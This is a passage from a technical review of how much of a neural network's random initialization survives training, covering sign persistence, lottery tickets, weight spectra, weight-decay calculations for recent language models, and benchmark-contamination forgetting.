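Plain gradient descent takes smaller steps as the gradient shrinks, whereas the dualized method's steps stay the same size. That difference alone could have made the dualized weights move further. But Bernstein and Newhouse divided the ordinary gradient by its spectral norm so that both methods would become unstable at the same learning rate, about 1.1. This also made both methods change the middle matrix by the same spectral norm at each step. The updates still differed in how they spread their size across directions. Turning the normalization off did not change the overall result.

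At a learning rate of 1, each step in this experiment had a spectral norm of 1/3. A dualized update to the middle matrix can have 1,024 singular values of that size, for a Frobenius norm of about 10.7. An orthogonal starting matrix of this shape has a Frobenius norm of 32, so a single step can move the weights by a third of their starting size. A rank-one update with the same spectral norm moves them by about 1%, and the low-rank updates of ordinary gradient descent do not move them much further.

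The batch size limits the effect. Each training image contributes a rank-one term to the gradient, so the gradient from a batch of B images has rank at most B. A batch of 1,024 images can update all 1,024 directions of the middle matrix. With batches of 128, as in the earlier study, a dualized update could have at most 128 nonzero singular values, and its Frobenius norm would be at most about 3.8. Bernstein and Newhouse therefore claim large movement only when the batch is not too small.

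### Which explanation fits both experiments

Bernstein and Newhouse conclude that how far the weights move depends on the optimizer. Their result is strong evidence against the idea that wide networks have good solutions only near their starting weights, because the network that lost its letter fitted the training data better than the one that kept it. In the earlier study, the letter disappeared only when training failed.

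The hypothesis of Jesus and colleagues concerns only networks trained with SGD. The newer experiment slightly supports it, because gradient descent again stayed near the starting weights. But the experiment also suggests that the hypothesis describes the path SGD takes rather than where good solutions lie. Whether the letter survives may also depend on the learning rate. The dualized method erased it at the top of its stable range of learning rates, and Bernstein and Newhouse do not claim that it did so at every lower rate.

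Both groups judged success on the training data. A solution far from the start could fit that data well and still do worse on new images, and the letter experiments provide no evidence either way.

Other recent work also finds that the optimizer matters. In *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network Weight Parameterization Initialization* (2026), which studies networks with a built-in limit on how much small input changes can alter the output, AdamW moved the weights a lot, while SGD usually left them much closer to their starting values. Das and colleagues found that Adam, AdamW and Muon brought networks with different starting scales towards a similar weight norm, whereas SGD at a low learning rate preserved the differences. This is weaker evidence about whether a drawn mark survives, because norms can converge while individual weights stay correlated with their starting values.

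### What the eye can miss

Both groups judged the letter by eye, a crude measurement. Suppose training adds changes that are unrelated to the starting weights and equally large everywhere, and let r be the correlation between starting and trained weights outside the letter. If the letter began as zeros, the weights inside it end up √(1 − r²) times as large as those outside, on average.

If r is 0.71, meaning that training changed the weights by as much as their initial size, the weights inside the letter are about 30% smaller than those outside it. The letter should still be easy to see at that point, so a visible letter does not show that a network is lazy. The plot of individual weights is better evidence that the 512-unit network stayed near its start. If r is 0.3, the difference is only about 5%, and the letter would be hard to make out. Yet in a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 weights, a correlation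 of 0.3 is about 300 standard deviations from zero. The weights can therefore keep a very strong statistical trace of a letter that is no longer visible, and Bernstein and Newhouse's images do not rule out such a trace.

The network also does not need the letter to classify images, and the unmarked networks trained equally well, so there was little pressure from the data to preserve or remove it. Its survival is evidence about how the weight values change during training, but not about whether a planted behaviour would survive. Other researchers have planted a different kind of mark, using templates in the signs of the weights.

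### Evidence from larger models

Both experiments used small, fully connected networks and small images. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat with a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, or with Muon at the scale of a language model. Some recent measurements address parts of the question.

Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, further trained language models with 1.2 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and measured the rank of the weight changes. The total change had an average stable rank of 5 to 19 with AdamW and 359 to 656 with Muon, so the difference in rank carries over to much larger networks. But the models started from pretrained weights, and neither optimizer came close to erasing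 them. AdamW moved the weights by about 0.1% of their size and Muon by 0.2 to 0.4%.

Rank probably explains little of why Muon moved the weights farther than AdamW in that study. Muon's changes were 1.7 to 3.7 times as large, but its separately tuned learning rates were 2 to 4 times as high. The version of Muon used in the study scales each update so that a typical weight moves about as far as it would under AdamW. Bernstein and Newhouse compared their method with gradient descent, so their result isn't evidence that Muon would erase a mark that AdamW would leave. Muon and AdamW may differ more in timing. According to *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026), an orthogonalized update produces a full-rank matrix in one step, while AdamW builds one from many low-rank steps. Under AdamW, matrices that started at zero were still gaining rank at the end of training.

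*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) indirectly measures how much of the initialization remains after pretraining from a random start. Two pretraining runs of a model with 1 billion parameters used the same seed, code and settings, but tiny numerical differences made their weights diverge. The final weights of the two runs had a cosine similarity of 0.110, compared with 0.0004 for models with different seeds. If the runs had only their starting weights in common, the final weights of each would have a correlation of about 0.33 with those starting weights, the square root of 0.110. The runs probably shared some early learning too, which would make the true correlation lower. At 0.33, a letter drawn by setting some starting weights to zero would end up with weights only about 6% smaller than those around it.

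## What inspection of trained weights finds: signs, subnetworks and spectra

In the letter experiments, researchers looked for a mark they had added to the starting weights. An ordinary random start has no visible mark, so finding traces of it in a trained network takes other methods. Researchers have compared the signs of weights before and after training, retrained small subnetworks from their original values, plotted singular values, and reset single layers to their starting values.

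### Do weights keep their starting signs?

The flip ratio is the share of weights whose sign after training differs from their starting sign. A random initialization has about as many positive weights as negative ones, so if the final signs didn't depend on the starting signs, the flip ratio would be about 0.5. Among a million weights, chance moves the ratio by only about 0.0005, so even a ratio of 0.49 would be clear evidence that some of the initialization persists.

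If the starting and trained weights are jointly normal with correlation r, the flip ratio is arccos(r)/π. A correlation of 0.9 gives a flip ratio of 0.14, one of 0.33 gives 0.39, and one of 0.1 gives 0.47. A network's weights can therefore lose most of their correlation with their starting values while well over half keep their original sign.

Sakai and Ichikawa (2026), in *Sign Lock-In*, tracked the flip ratio in a 12-block transformer as it learned to predict synthetic text. They plotted it separately for the token embeddings (the table that turns each token into a vector), each block, and the output layer. The ratio rose early in training and then typically stayed "well below 0.5", so most weights kept their starting signs.

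Sakai and Ichikawa also examined the signs of the weights in three released models: the language model TinyLlama-1.1B and the image classifiers ResNet18 and MLP-Mixer-B16. The signs look almost random, and the best general-purpose compression program shrank them by only 2 to 4%. The two researchers suggest that this randomness comes from initialization. This cannot be established from the released models alone, because training that flipped a random half of the signs would leave a pattern that looks just as random. The evidence that signs persist from initialization is the flip ratio, which compares each weight with its starting value.

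Networks with binary weights seem to be an exception. Longour and colleagues found that 49 to 50% of the signs in their binary networks had changed, although Sakai and Ichikawa cite other studies in which fewer than 50% changed.

### Why repeated sign changes are rare

Sakai and Ichikawa explain the persistence of signs with a theorem about a single weight. The weight is in the boundary region if its absolute value is at most a small threshold ε, and in the outer region if its absolute value is at least a larger threshold ρ. An effective flip is a move from the outer region on one side of zero to the outer region on the other, so small fluctuations across zero don't count.

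The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose no training step moves the weight by more than ε. The weight then cannot jump over the boundary region, so every effective flip includes a visit to it.
2. Let h be the probability that the weight, having been in the outer region, visits the boundary region at least once during training. Suppose also that each time it gets back to the outer region, the probability of another visit is at most g, which is less than 1.
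3. A second visit then has probability at most h·g, a third at most h·g², and a kth at most h·g^(k−1). Since k effective flips need at least k visits, their probability is at most h·g^(k−1) + δ, where δ is the probability that some step was larger than step 1 allows.

With h = 0.16 and g = 0.2, for example, at most 3.2% of weights would flip twice and 0.64% three times, ignoring δ.

The theorem limits repeated flips much more than first flips. For k = 1 the bound is h + δ, and the theorem does not guarantee that h is small. Sakai and Ichikawa bound h separately, since a weight cannot reach zero if it starts farther from zero than the total length of its steps. But this bound is useless for most real training. A thousand steps of 0.0003 add up to 0.3, which is 15 times the typical starting weight of 0.02 in their experiments. Real weights move much less than this because many of their steps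 cancel, so the number of signs that survive has to be measured.

Sakai and Ichikawa derive conditions under which the assumption about g holds for SGD. Gradient steps towards zero have to reduce the loss on average, and the loss can fall only so far, which limits the total pull towards zero. They expect similar arguments to work for Adam but do not prove it. The weight decay in AdamW pulls weights towards zero whether or not this lowers the loss, and the proof does not bound that pull.

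Weight decay alone cannot change a weight's sign, since it multiplies the weight by a positive number. However, it brings weights closer to zero, where a smaller gradient update can flip their signs.

### How far the sign measurements reach

| Experiment | Training | Optimizer and weight decay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-block transformer | 5,000 steps on synthetic text | Adam, learning rate 0.0003, no decay listed | Flip ratio well below 0.5 |
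| 12 transformers, 32 million to 12.9 billion weights | 1,000 steps on Shakespeare | AdamW, learning rate 0.0003, decay 0.01 | h and g both fall with size |
| Pythia-1B | 143,000 steps, 300 billion tokens | Adam, sources differ on decay | No effective flip in 84% of sampled weights |

Sakai and Ichikawa base their claim that signs are more stable in larger models on the sweep over model sizes. From the smallest model to the largest, h fell by nearly a factor of ten, and g came close to zero. But each training step used a single passage of 64 characters, so even the model with 12.9 billion weights saw only 64,000 characters. Weight decay at this strength would shrink a weight by about 0.3% over the run. The sweep shows that fewer signs flip in larger models at the very beginning of training, which is weak evidence about a full pretraining run.

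Pythia-1B is a much better test of that. Its developers saved the random starting weights at step 0 and many later checkpoints, as *Pythia* (2023) describes. Sakai and Ichikawa sampled 200,000 of the model's weights and counted their effective flips. They found none in 84.0% of the weights, one in 12.7%, two in 2.6% and more in the rest. An even number of flips returns a weight to its original side of zero, so only about 13% should have ended on the opposite side.

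A flip ratio of 0.13 is hard to reconcile with other evidence. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.91 between starting and trained weights, so two runs from the same start would end with a correlation of about 0.83 even if they shared nothing else. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, two such runs of another 1-billion-parameter model had a similarity of only 0.110. That model's training recipe differed from that of the model with the 0.13 flip ratio, which could account for part of the gap.

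The flip count may also be too low. Sakai and Ichikawa do not state which checkpoints they compared, and the published checkpoints are mostly 1,000 steps apart after the first 512 steps. A weight could move from 0.005 in one checkpoint to −0.005 in the next without being recorded in the boundary region, and a count that relies on recorded visits to that region would miss the flip. Comparing the signs at step 0 with those at the end would avoid this problem, and both sets of weights are public.

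The strength of Pythia's weight decay is also uncertain, and any calculation of how much of the initialization should remain depends on it. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) gives 0.1 for the sizes it studies, which do not include the 1-billion-parameter model. The configuration table in *Pythia* lists a value below 0.1 for the whole suite.

Sakai and Ichikawa also report that signs flipped more often with higher learning rates, smaller batches and narrower networks. A constant learning rate preserved signs less well than one that falls during training. In a convolutional network, a common type of image model, 91% of the weights had no effective flip.

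### Planting a pattern of signs

If signs persist, a developer can choose them in advance. Sakai and Ichikawa wanted to do this to save storage. Random signs take one bit per weight to store, but a computer can regenerate a simple pattern from a short description. They made their sign pattern by multiplying two random matrices, each with two columns, and keeping the signs of the product. The sizes of the starting weights stayed random.

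To keep the template through training, they redrew any starting weight that was too close to zero and added a penalty that pushed small weights away from zero. The penalty stayed at full strength for the first half of training and then faded out. In a small transformer trained for 12,000 steps with AdamW, these measures cut the share of weights changing sign at each step to about 0.001. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by about one point.

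Even at a rate of 0.001 per step, each weight changes sign an average of 12 times over the run. Many of these changes are probably weights near zero crossing back and forth, so we can't infer from the rate how much of the template remained at the end. The final signs are better evidence, because they were much easier to approximate with a simple matrix than those of an ordinary network. For the storage experiments, Sakai and Ichikawa enforced the template by restoring any flipped sign after every step.

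Training with the template, the redrawn weights and the penalty made perplexity 0.39 worse than ordinary training in a model with 0.3 million parameters. In models with 4.8 million to 512 million parameters, the difference was at most 0.1 in either direction. These larger networks could therefore learn about equally well with signs set by the template, which suggests that a network may keep its random signs simply because changing them would help little. The experiment shows that a planted pattern can survive with help, but unlike the letter experiments, it doesn't test whether one survives normal training.

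### Lottery tickets: which starting values does a small subnetwork need?

Earlier research asked whether a network's starting values matter for learning. Pruning removes weights from a trained network, usually the smallest ones. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle and Carbin pruned small image classifiers, reset the surviving weights to their starting values, and trained again. *Evaluating Lottery Tickets Under Distributional Shifts* (2019) describes the usual procedure, which repeats this in rounds, each removing a fixed share of the surviving weights. At 20% per round, about 11% of the weights remain after ten rounds.

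Frankle and Carbin found that some small subnetworks could match the full network's accuracy when trained from their original starting values. When they kept the same connections but drew new random starting values, the subnetworks learned more slowly and were less accurate. They called the successful combinations of connections and starting values "winning tickets".

Frankle and Carbin found that the weights in winning tickets moved farther during training than the other weights did, which is evidence against the idea that the important weights begin close to their final values. Their work on winning tickets is about which initializations allow a sparse network to learn, and it does not measure how much of the initialization remains after training.

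Persistence may still help explain why winning tickets work. Pruning keeps the weights that are large after training, and if trained weights correlate with their initial values, many of these were also large at initialization. *Lottery Ticket Preserves Weight Correlation* (2021) attributes the advantage of the original initialization largely to this correlation, which is stronger at low learning rates. On this account, winning tickets arise partly because training did not move the weights very far.

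In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) gave the weights that survived pruning new sizes but kept their original signs, and the subnetworks still trained well. With random signs they did not, so in these small networks the starting signs mattered more than the starting sizes. Zhou and colleagues also found that pruning a random network, without training its weights, could bring it to 86% accuracy on handwritten digits and 41% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%. Choosing which random weights to keep can therefore partly substitute for training them.

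The original method did not carry over well to larger networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues had to rewind the surviving weights to an early training checkpoint instead of step 0. This worked once the network had become stable, meaning that two copies trained from that checkpoint on differently ordered data ended up in the same region of low loss. The useful starting point therefore already contained something learned from data. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos reported in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) that deeper networks also did badly when their weights kept only the signs from an early checkpoint and got new random magnitudes.

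*Find A Winning Sign* (2025) transfers the connections and signs of a trained sparse network to any random initialization. Error does not rise much along the straight path in weight space between the resulting network and the trained one, which suggests that the new initialization could reach comparable accuracy. The signs come from the end of training, so they can include what the network learned as well as what it inherited from its original initialization. If the method works as the paper suggests, a good sparse network does not need its original starting values.

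### What the singular values reveal

The singular values of a large random matrix are predictable. If an m × n matrix has independent entries with standard deviation s, nearly all its singular values fall between s|√m − √n| and s(√m + √n), and their distribution within this range has a known shape. For a 4,096 × 1,024 matrix with s = 1/64, the range is 0.5 to 1.5. Researchers call the values in this range the bulk.

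Training often adds a few strong directions to a weight matrix, and these can show up as outliers above the bulk of its singular values, but weak additions remain hidden. For example, if the bulk of a square random matrix runs from 0 to 2, adding an unrelated rank-one matrix of strength θ produces an outlier at θ + 1/θ, but only if θ is greater than 1. An addition of strength 2 produces an outlier at 2.5, while one of strength 0.9 produces no visible outlier. A layer may therefore have learned something even if its spectrum still looks random.

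In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022) examined when the bulk changes. They trained the same two-layer network, with 1,000 inputs and 1,500 hidden units, in four ways on 2,000 artificial examples.

| Training method | Learning rate | Spectrum after training | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on all the data | 5.0 | Bulk unchanged | 0.364 |
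| SGD | 0.1 | Bulk unchanged | 0.369 |
| SGD | 22.0 | Bulk with an outlier | 0.238 |
| Adam | 0.092 | Heavy tail | 0.211 |

In a heavy-tailed spectrum, the large values spread out gradually instead of stopping at the edge of a bulk. Wang and colleagues proved that for gradient descent with a small learning rate, the spectrum stays the same in the limit of large networks and datasets. At the high SGD learning rate, the outlier's direction lined up with the pattern in the data, so the outlier reflected learning. The linearized, lazy version of the network had a test error of 0.319, which was lower than in both runs with an unchanged bulk and higher than in both runs with a changed spectrum.

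Wang and colleagues saw similar behaviour in conventional networks trained on real data. They note that earlier surveys found heavy tails in many of the best pretrained models, but their own experiments show that a heavy tail does not in itself cause good performance.

An unchanged bulk is weak evidence that the starting weights are still there, because the bulk depends on the size and independence of the entries, not on their particular values. A fresh random draw of the same scale would have similar singular values, but its correlation with the old weights would be about zero. Training could slowly do something similar if weight decay removed the original values while gradient noise added new random ones. Heavy tails also do not show that the starting weights are gone, because a matrix can gain many strong directions and still correlate with its starting values. Telling these cases apart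 requires comparing the trained matrix with the saved starting one, entry by entry or direction by direction.

Non-random structure in the weights can also be misleading, because structure that does not depend on the data did not necessarily come from the initialization. *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks* (de Jong, Meigel and Rulands, 2025) shows that training itself can create such structure. When the starting weights are small and nearly uniform, units with strong incoming weights also develop strong outgoing ones, and these units link up into channels through the network. The pattern appeared on four datasets and broke down when the starting weights varied more. The random starting weights may still influence which units end up in the channels, because training amplifies small differences between units.

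### Putting single layers back to their starting values

Zhang, Bengio and Singer ran a more direct test in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019). They took a trained image classifier, reset one layer to its exact starting values, left the others unchanged, and measured accuracy without retraining. Accuracy fell to chance when they reset some layers, which they called critical, but barely dropped when they reset others, which they called ambient. In simple fully connected networks, the first layer was critical and most later ones were not.

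They compared this reset with giving the layer fresh random values from the same distribution. In the simple networks, the fresh values ruined accuracy even for layers that had tolerated the reset. Both replacements remove everything the layer learned and have the same scale and spectrum, so they differ only in the particular random draw.

The comparison therefore shows that the rest of the trained network still depends on an ambient layer's initial weights. During training, the other layers learned to use the features that those random weights happened to produce. If training had replaced the weights with unrelated ones, the other layers would have adapted to the new weights, and restoring the initial ones should have done as much damage as a fresh draw. Neither a flip ratio nor a spectrum can establish this dependence.

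A network trained from another seed would adapt to its own random weights and might reach the same accuracy, so this dependence does not mean that the random draw made the network better or changed its overall behaviour. The result also comes from image classifiers. Long runs with strong weight decay might remove most of a layer's starting values, and such training could leave no layer that tolerates the reset.

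## Calculation: how much of the start weight decay leaves

How much weight decay shrinks the starting weights depends only on the learning rates, the decay strength and the number of steps, so anyone with a model's training schedule can calculate it without seeing the weights.

### Unrolling the updates

An AdamW step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηₜλ and then subtracts ηₜuₜ, where ηₜ is the learning rate at step t, λ is the strength of the decay and uₜ is Adam's update. After two steps,

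w₂ = (1 − η₂λ)(1 − η₁λ)w₀ − (1 − η₂λ)η₁u₁ − η₂u₂.

The second step has shrunk both the starting weights and the first update. Continuing to the last step, T, gives

w_T = P₀w₀ − Σₜ Pₜηₜuₜ,

where Pₜ is the product of (1 − ηᵢλ) over all steps i after t. P₀ is the direct share of the starting weights, meaning the fraction of w₀ that is still a term in the sum. Because each ηλ is tiny, P₀ is very close to e^(−λS), where S is the sum of all the learning rates.

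Suppose the decay is 0.1 and the learning rate averages 0.00015, as it would if it fell steadily from 0.0003 to zero.

| Steps | λS | Direct share of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 86% |
| 100,000 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 1,000,000 | 15 | 0.00003% |

If the sum of the updates is uncorrelated with the starting weights, and the weights end at their original overall size, the direct share equals the correlation between starting and trained weights. If their overall size has grown by 85%, the correlation is about half the direct share. After 100,000 steps, the correlation would be 0.12 to 0.22, which is easy to detect. After a million steps, it would be about 3 × 10⁻⁷, and the network would need about ten trillion weights for that to be even one standard deviation from zero.

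The result for Pythia-1B depends heavily on its weight decay, which is uncertain. At the average learning rate in this example, the model's 143,000 steps would leave a direct share of 12% with a decay of 0.1 and 81% with a decay of 0.01. Its low flip ratio, about 0.13 by Sakai and Ichikawa's counts, is easier to explain with the weaker decay, but could also occur with the stronger decay if the updates tended to reinforce the starting signs.

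### Trained weights as a moving average

In *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, Wang and Aitchison (2024) rewrite the AdamW step as

wₜ = (1 − 1/τ)wₜ₋₁ + (1/τ)(−uₜ/λ), with τ = 1/(ηλ).

This is the formula for an exponential moving average, in which each new value gets a weight of 1/τ and all earlier values shrink by the same fraction. The trained weights are therefore an average of past updates, scaled by −1/λ. The timescale τ is roughly the number of steps the average covers, and an update from τ steps ago counts 37% as much as the latest one. In the example, τ is about 67,000 steps, so a million-step run lasts about 15 timescales. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) also interprets the weights as this kind of average and treats weight decay as a control on how quickly old gradients fade from them.

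Wang and Aitchison trained image classifiers and a small language model on datasets of different sizes. The best timescale, measured in passes through the data, stayed roughly constant, so the best decay was weaker for larger datasets. If developers followed this rule and kept the number of passes fixed, longer runs would not erase more of the start. A run of five timescales leaves a direct share of 0.7% whether it takes 10,000 steps or a million. If the decay and the average learning rate are fixed instead, the share falls exponentially with the number of steps.

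*Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) extends the moving average to learning rates that change during training. It describes the contribution of the initial random weights as a bias that training should reduce. A high learning rate early in training reduces it, and a low one later averages out the noise in the gradients. In the million-step example, if the learning rate falls linearly to zero, the initial weights' direct share drops to about 0.001% by the halfway point.

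### The direct share in recent language models

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives enough detail to do the calculation for a very large model. The model trained on 45 trillion tokens in batches of 100.6 million, or about 447,000 steps. After a short warm-up, the learning rate stayed at 0.00026 until 28 trillion tokens, fell to a tenth of that by 40 trillion, and stayed there. Most of the weight matrices were trained with Muon and a weight decay of 0.1. Muon's decay has the same form as AdamW's, so the same identity applies.

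*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the schedules of two smaller open models. The figures below for these models assume a weight decay of 0.1, which Bergsma and colleagues call typical for language models.

| Model | Steps | Sum of learning rates | Direct share of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 447,000 | 90 | 0.012% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 1.41 million | 214 | 0.00000005% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 656,000 | 230 | 0.00000001% |

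DeepSeek's model was trained on more than seven times as much data as the Olmo models but kept a far larger share of its start. Its batches were much larger, so it took fewer steps, and its learning rates summed over all steps come to less than half as much as theirs. The number of training tokens is therefore a poor predictor of how much of the start remains.

Someone with the random starting weights could in principle detect even a share of 0.012%, because the model has 552 billion parameters, not counting some specialised components. If the updates are unrelated to the start and the weights have kept their original size, this share corresponds to a correlation of 0.00012, which is nearly 90 standard deviations from zero across that many weights. It would account for only about a hundred-millionth of the variance. In the Olmo models, the direct share would be thousands of times too small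 to detect.

### Parameters without decay

Developers often exempt some parameters from weight decay. A training run in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) used a decay of 0.1 on most weights but none on the embeddings, the output layer or the normalization weights, which rescale the signals between layers. Wang and Aitchison also exempted normalization layers. DeepSeek's developers applied decay to normalization layers, but their update rule for the embeddings and output layer appears to have no decay term.

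For parameters exempt from weight decay, the direct share stays at 100% however long training lasts, although larger updates can still outweigh the start. Normalization weights usually start at one, so the starting value they retain doesn't depend on the seed. Embeddings usually start at random values, and without decay, the row for a token that never occurs in the training data would keep those values exactly if the embedding table is separate from the output layer.

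Weight decay alone does not remove the trace of initialization. In Pythia-160M, the rows for unused tokens shrank but kept their direction because they received no other updates.

### Tests with leaked benchmark answers

The same identity gives any update's direct share of the final weights, which suggests how long the data behind that update should keep affecting the model. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested this with contamination, the leaking of test questions and their answers into training data. They inserted questions from seven benchmarks into the training data between 4 and 144 times and held other questions back. The gap in accuracy between the two groups measures how much the model still benefits from training on the answers.

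In one experiment, the training data for a language model with 124 million parameters contained the leaked questions only between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. At 7.5 billion tokens, the model still did better on the leaked questions at every level of repetition. At 17.5 billion, the gap had disappeared even for questions that had appeared 144 times. When the researchers trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead of on new data, the advantage levelled off above zero.

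They then continued training the contaminated model with four strengths of weight decay. Stronger decay made it forget faster, and in every case its advantage, measured by the loss, shrank faster than the direct share of the old updates. Without decay, the model still forgot much of what it had seen, though somewhat more slowly, and kept a small advantage on the questions repeated 144 times.

In a larger test, Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained checkpoint of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on four benchmarks, four times each. Its accuracy rose by an average of 17 percentage points. After 25,000 more steps, or 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain was gone. At the decay and average learning rate in the earlier example, 25,000 steps would remove 31% of an update's direct share. That is much less than 87%, although accuracy need not fall in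 proportion to the share.

Forgetting was consistently faster than the calculation predicted, so Bordt and colleagues used the calculation as a rough upper limit on how much a model remembers in runs too expensive to repeat.

| Model | What the calculation gives at the end of training |
|---|---|
| 124-million-parameter model | Even the initialization has not fully decayed |
| OLMo-7B | Updates from the first 40% of training have decayed to about zero |
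| Llama 3 405B (decay assumed to be 0.1) | Updates from the first 10% have decayed to about zero |

The starting weights come before every update, so their direct share in the two larger models is also about zero. Bordt and colleagues conclude that these models have probably forgotten the data from those early stages. They tested only exact copies of benchmark questions, in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and caution that random strings might behave differently.

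In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the contamination test while training a model with about 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 210 billion tokens. They spread the leaked questions across the whole run. At the end of training, the advantage was about 1 percentage point for questions repeated four times and 19 points for those repeated 144 times. Some of the repetitions came late in training, so this advantage does not show that the model retained the early ones.

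### Forgotten in behaviour but still in the weights

Old data can still affect a model's weights after its effect on the model's performance has disappeared. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained pretrained models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion more tokens, and put five copies of a mathematics test and a coding test into the first 2 billion. By the end, the contaminated models did about as well on the tests as clean ones. Both then received the same further training on clean examples of similar problems. After that, the contaminated models scored higher by more than 2 percentage points in most comparisons, and by as much as 4.

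The calculation makes this less surprising. The run took only about 6,000 steps, at a low learning rate. Even at the average learning rate in the earlier example and a weight decay of 0.1, the updates from the contaminated data would have kept more than 90% of their direct share, so the experiment is not evidence that information can return after its direct share has fallen to zero. The error bars also leave out variation between training runs, which could account for part of a gap this small.

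Further training does not always bring contamination back. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning made models forget test problems they had seen in pretraining. That contamination was in the original pretraining rather than an added stage, which may explain the difference.

### Why a direct share of zero is not independence

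The identity separates the starting weights from the updates, but the updates also depend on the starting weights. The optimizer computes the first update at w₀, and every later update at weights that w₀ helped to determine. Bergsma and colleagues acknowledge that the moving-average reading leaves out this dependence, and Bordt and colleagues make the same point about early training data.

Suppose a network has a single weight, and its loss has two equally good minima, near +1 and −1, with a hill between them at zero. A weight that starts at +0.1 moves to the minimum near +1, and one that starts at −0.1 moves to the minimum near −1. After a million steps, weight decay has left 0.00003% of the starting value, and the updates account for practically all of the final value. But the final weight still has the same sign as the starting weight, because that sign determined the direction of every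 update.

Large networks have many such choices. For example, the random start can determine which hidden unit learns which feature. Permutation symmetry makes every ordering of the units equally good, so training does not favor a different one.

The influence of the start can also grow during training. Take plain gradient descent with weight decay, and change the starting weights slightly in a direction where the loss has curvature h. The gradient changes by h times the difference, so each step multiplies the difference by

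1 − η(λ + h).

The direct share accounts only for the weight decay λ, not the curvature h. If h is positive, the difference shrinks faster than the direct share, which may partly explain why models forget data faster than the calculation predicts. If h is −0.1 and the decay is 0.1, the two cancel and the difference persists indefinitely. If h stayed at −0.2 with the same decay, a million steps at a learning rate of 0.00015 would multiply the difference by about 3 million, although in practice the curvature would change long before then.

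Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, use a similar product, without the decay term, to estimate how removing one training example would change the final model. In Pythia-410M, trained on 1% of its usual data, examples had a large influence during a very brief period at the start, little during a long middle stretch, and more again towards the end. A moving average alone would not predict the early peak, since it gives older updates less weight. The result suggests that early conditions can affect a model by changing the path training takes. But the run was short, so decay had little time to act, and the experiment varied the data rather than the random start. Das and colleagues varied the start itself and found that the effect of its scale faded with accumulated regularization rather than with the number of passes through the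 data.

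## Sweeps over starting conditions: does the trained model behave differently?

To test whether a model's behaviour depends on its initial weights, researchers train the same network many times and change only those weights. They can vary the scale of the random weights, or the random draw at a fixed scale. Changing the scale alters an image classifier's accuracy by zero to 26 percentage points, depending on the training method. A new draw usually has little effect on overall accuracy, but it can change which answers the model gives and what it learns internally.

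### Changing the scale

Das and colleagues trained 6,250 copies of ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They drew the starting weights with variance σ²/n, where n is the number of inputs to a unit, and tried 25 values of σ from 0.1 to 2.5. For each σ, they ran every combination of five optimizers and five batch sizes with ten seeds. Every run lasted 300 epochs and started at a learning rate of 0.001, which is low for SGD. They recorded test accuracy at the epoch with the lowest loss on separate validation images. They define initialization memory as the accuracy gap between the best and worst values of σ.

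With plain SGD and batches of 128 images, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest initialization scale to 58.6% at the largest. The networks reached at least 99.5% accuracy on the training images at every scale, so the drop did not come from a failure to fit the data. Training for 5,000 epochs left the gap almost unchanged, although that test used only one seed.

Under the same conditions, the gap was 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon. Adam has no weight decay in this experiment, so decay cannot explain its small gap. The scale can also have little effect with SGD, whose gap was 0.3 points with a learning rate of 0.01 and a strong penalty on large weights. A standard, well-tuned recipe with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and randomly altered training images gave 94.2% accuracy, the highest in the study, at both σ = 0.1 and σ = 2.5. Das and colleagues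 tried only these two scales with that recipe.

An optimizer can show a small gap between initialization scales and still be less accurate. With batches of 16, Adam scored 83 to 84% at every scale, while SGD with a low learning rate scored 88% from the smallest scale. In networks with 56 or 110 layers, SGD often failed to fit even the training images when initialized at a large scale, so the gap there partly reflects training failures.

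### Three forgetting clocks

Das and colleagues explain these differences with a network of just two weights, u and v, whose output is their product. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to the product, a step of gradient descent changes u to u − ηgv and v to v − ηgu. The difference D = u² − v² then becomes

D(1 − η²g²).

The terms proportional to η cancel, so D hardly changes when the steps are small. Many pairs of weights have a product of 1, and D determines which pair the network reaches. From a start of u = 1 and v = 6, D is −35, and very small steps lead to a solution with u² + v² of about 35, compared with the minimum of 2 at u = v = 1. Both solutions fit the target, but the first retains the large weights from initialization.

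Three processes can change D, and their effects accumulate at different rates. Here B is the batch size, λ is the strength of weight decay, and the sums run over all training steps.

| Process | Forgetting clock |
|---|---|
| Noise from taking finite steps on random batches | (1/B) Σ η² |
| Weight decay | λ Σ η |
| Adam's rescaling of each weight's gradient | Σ η |

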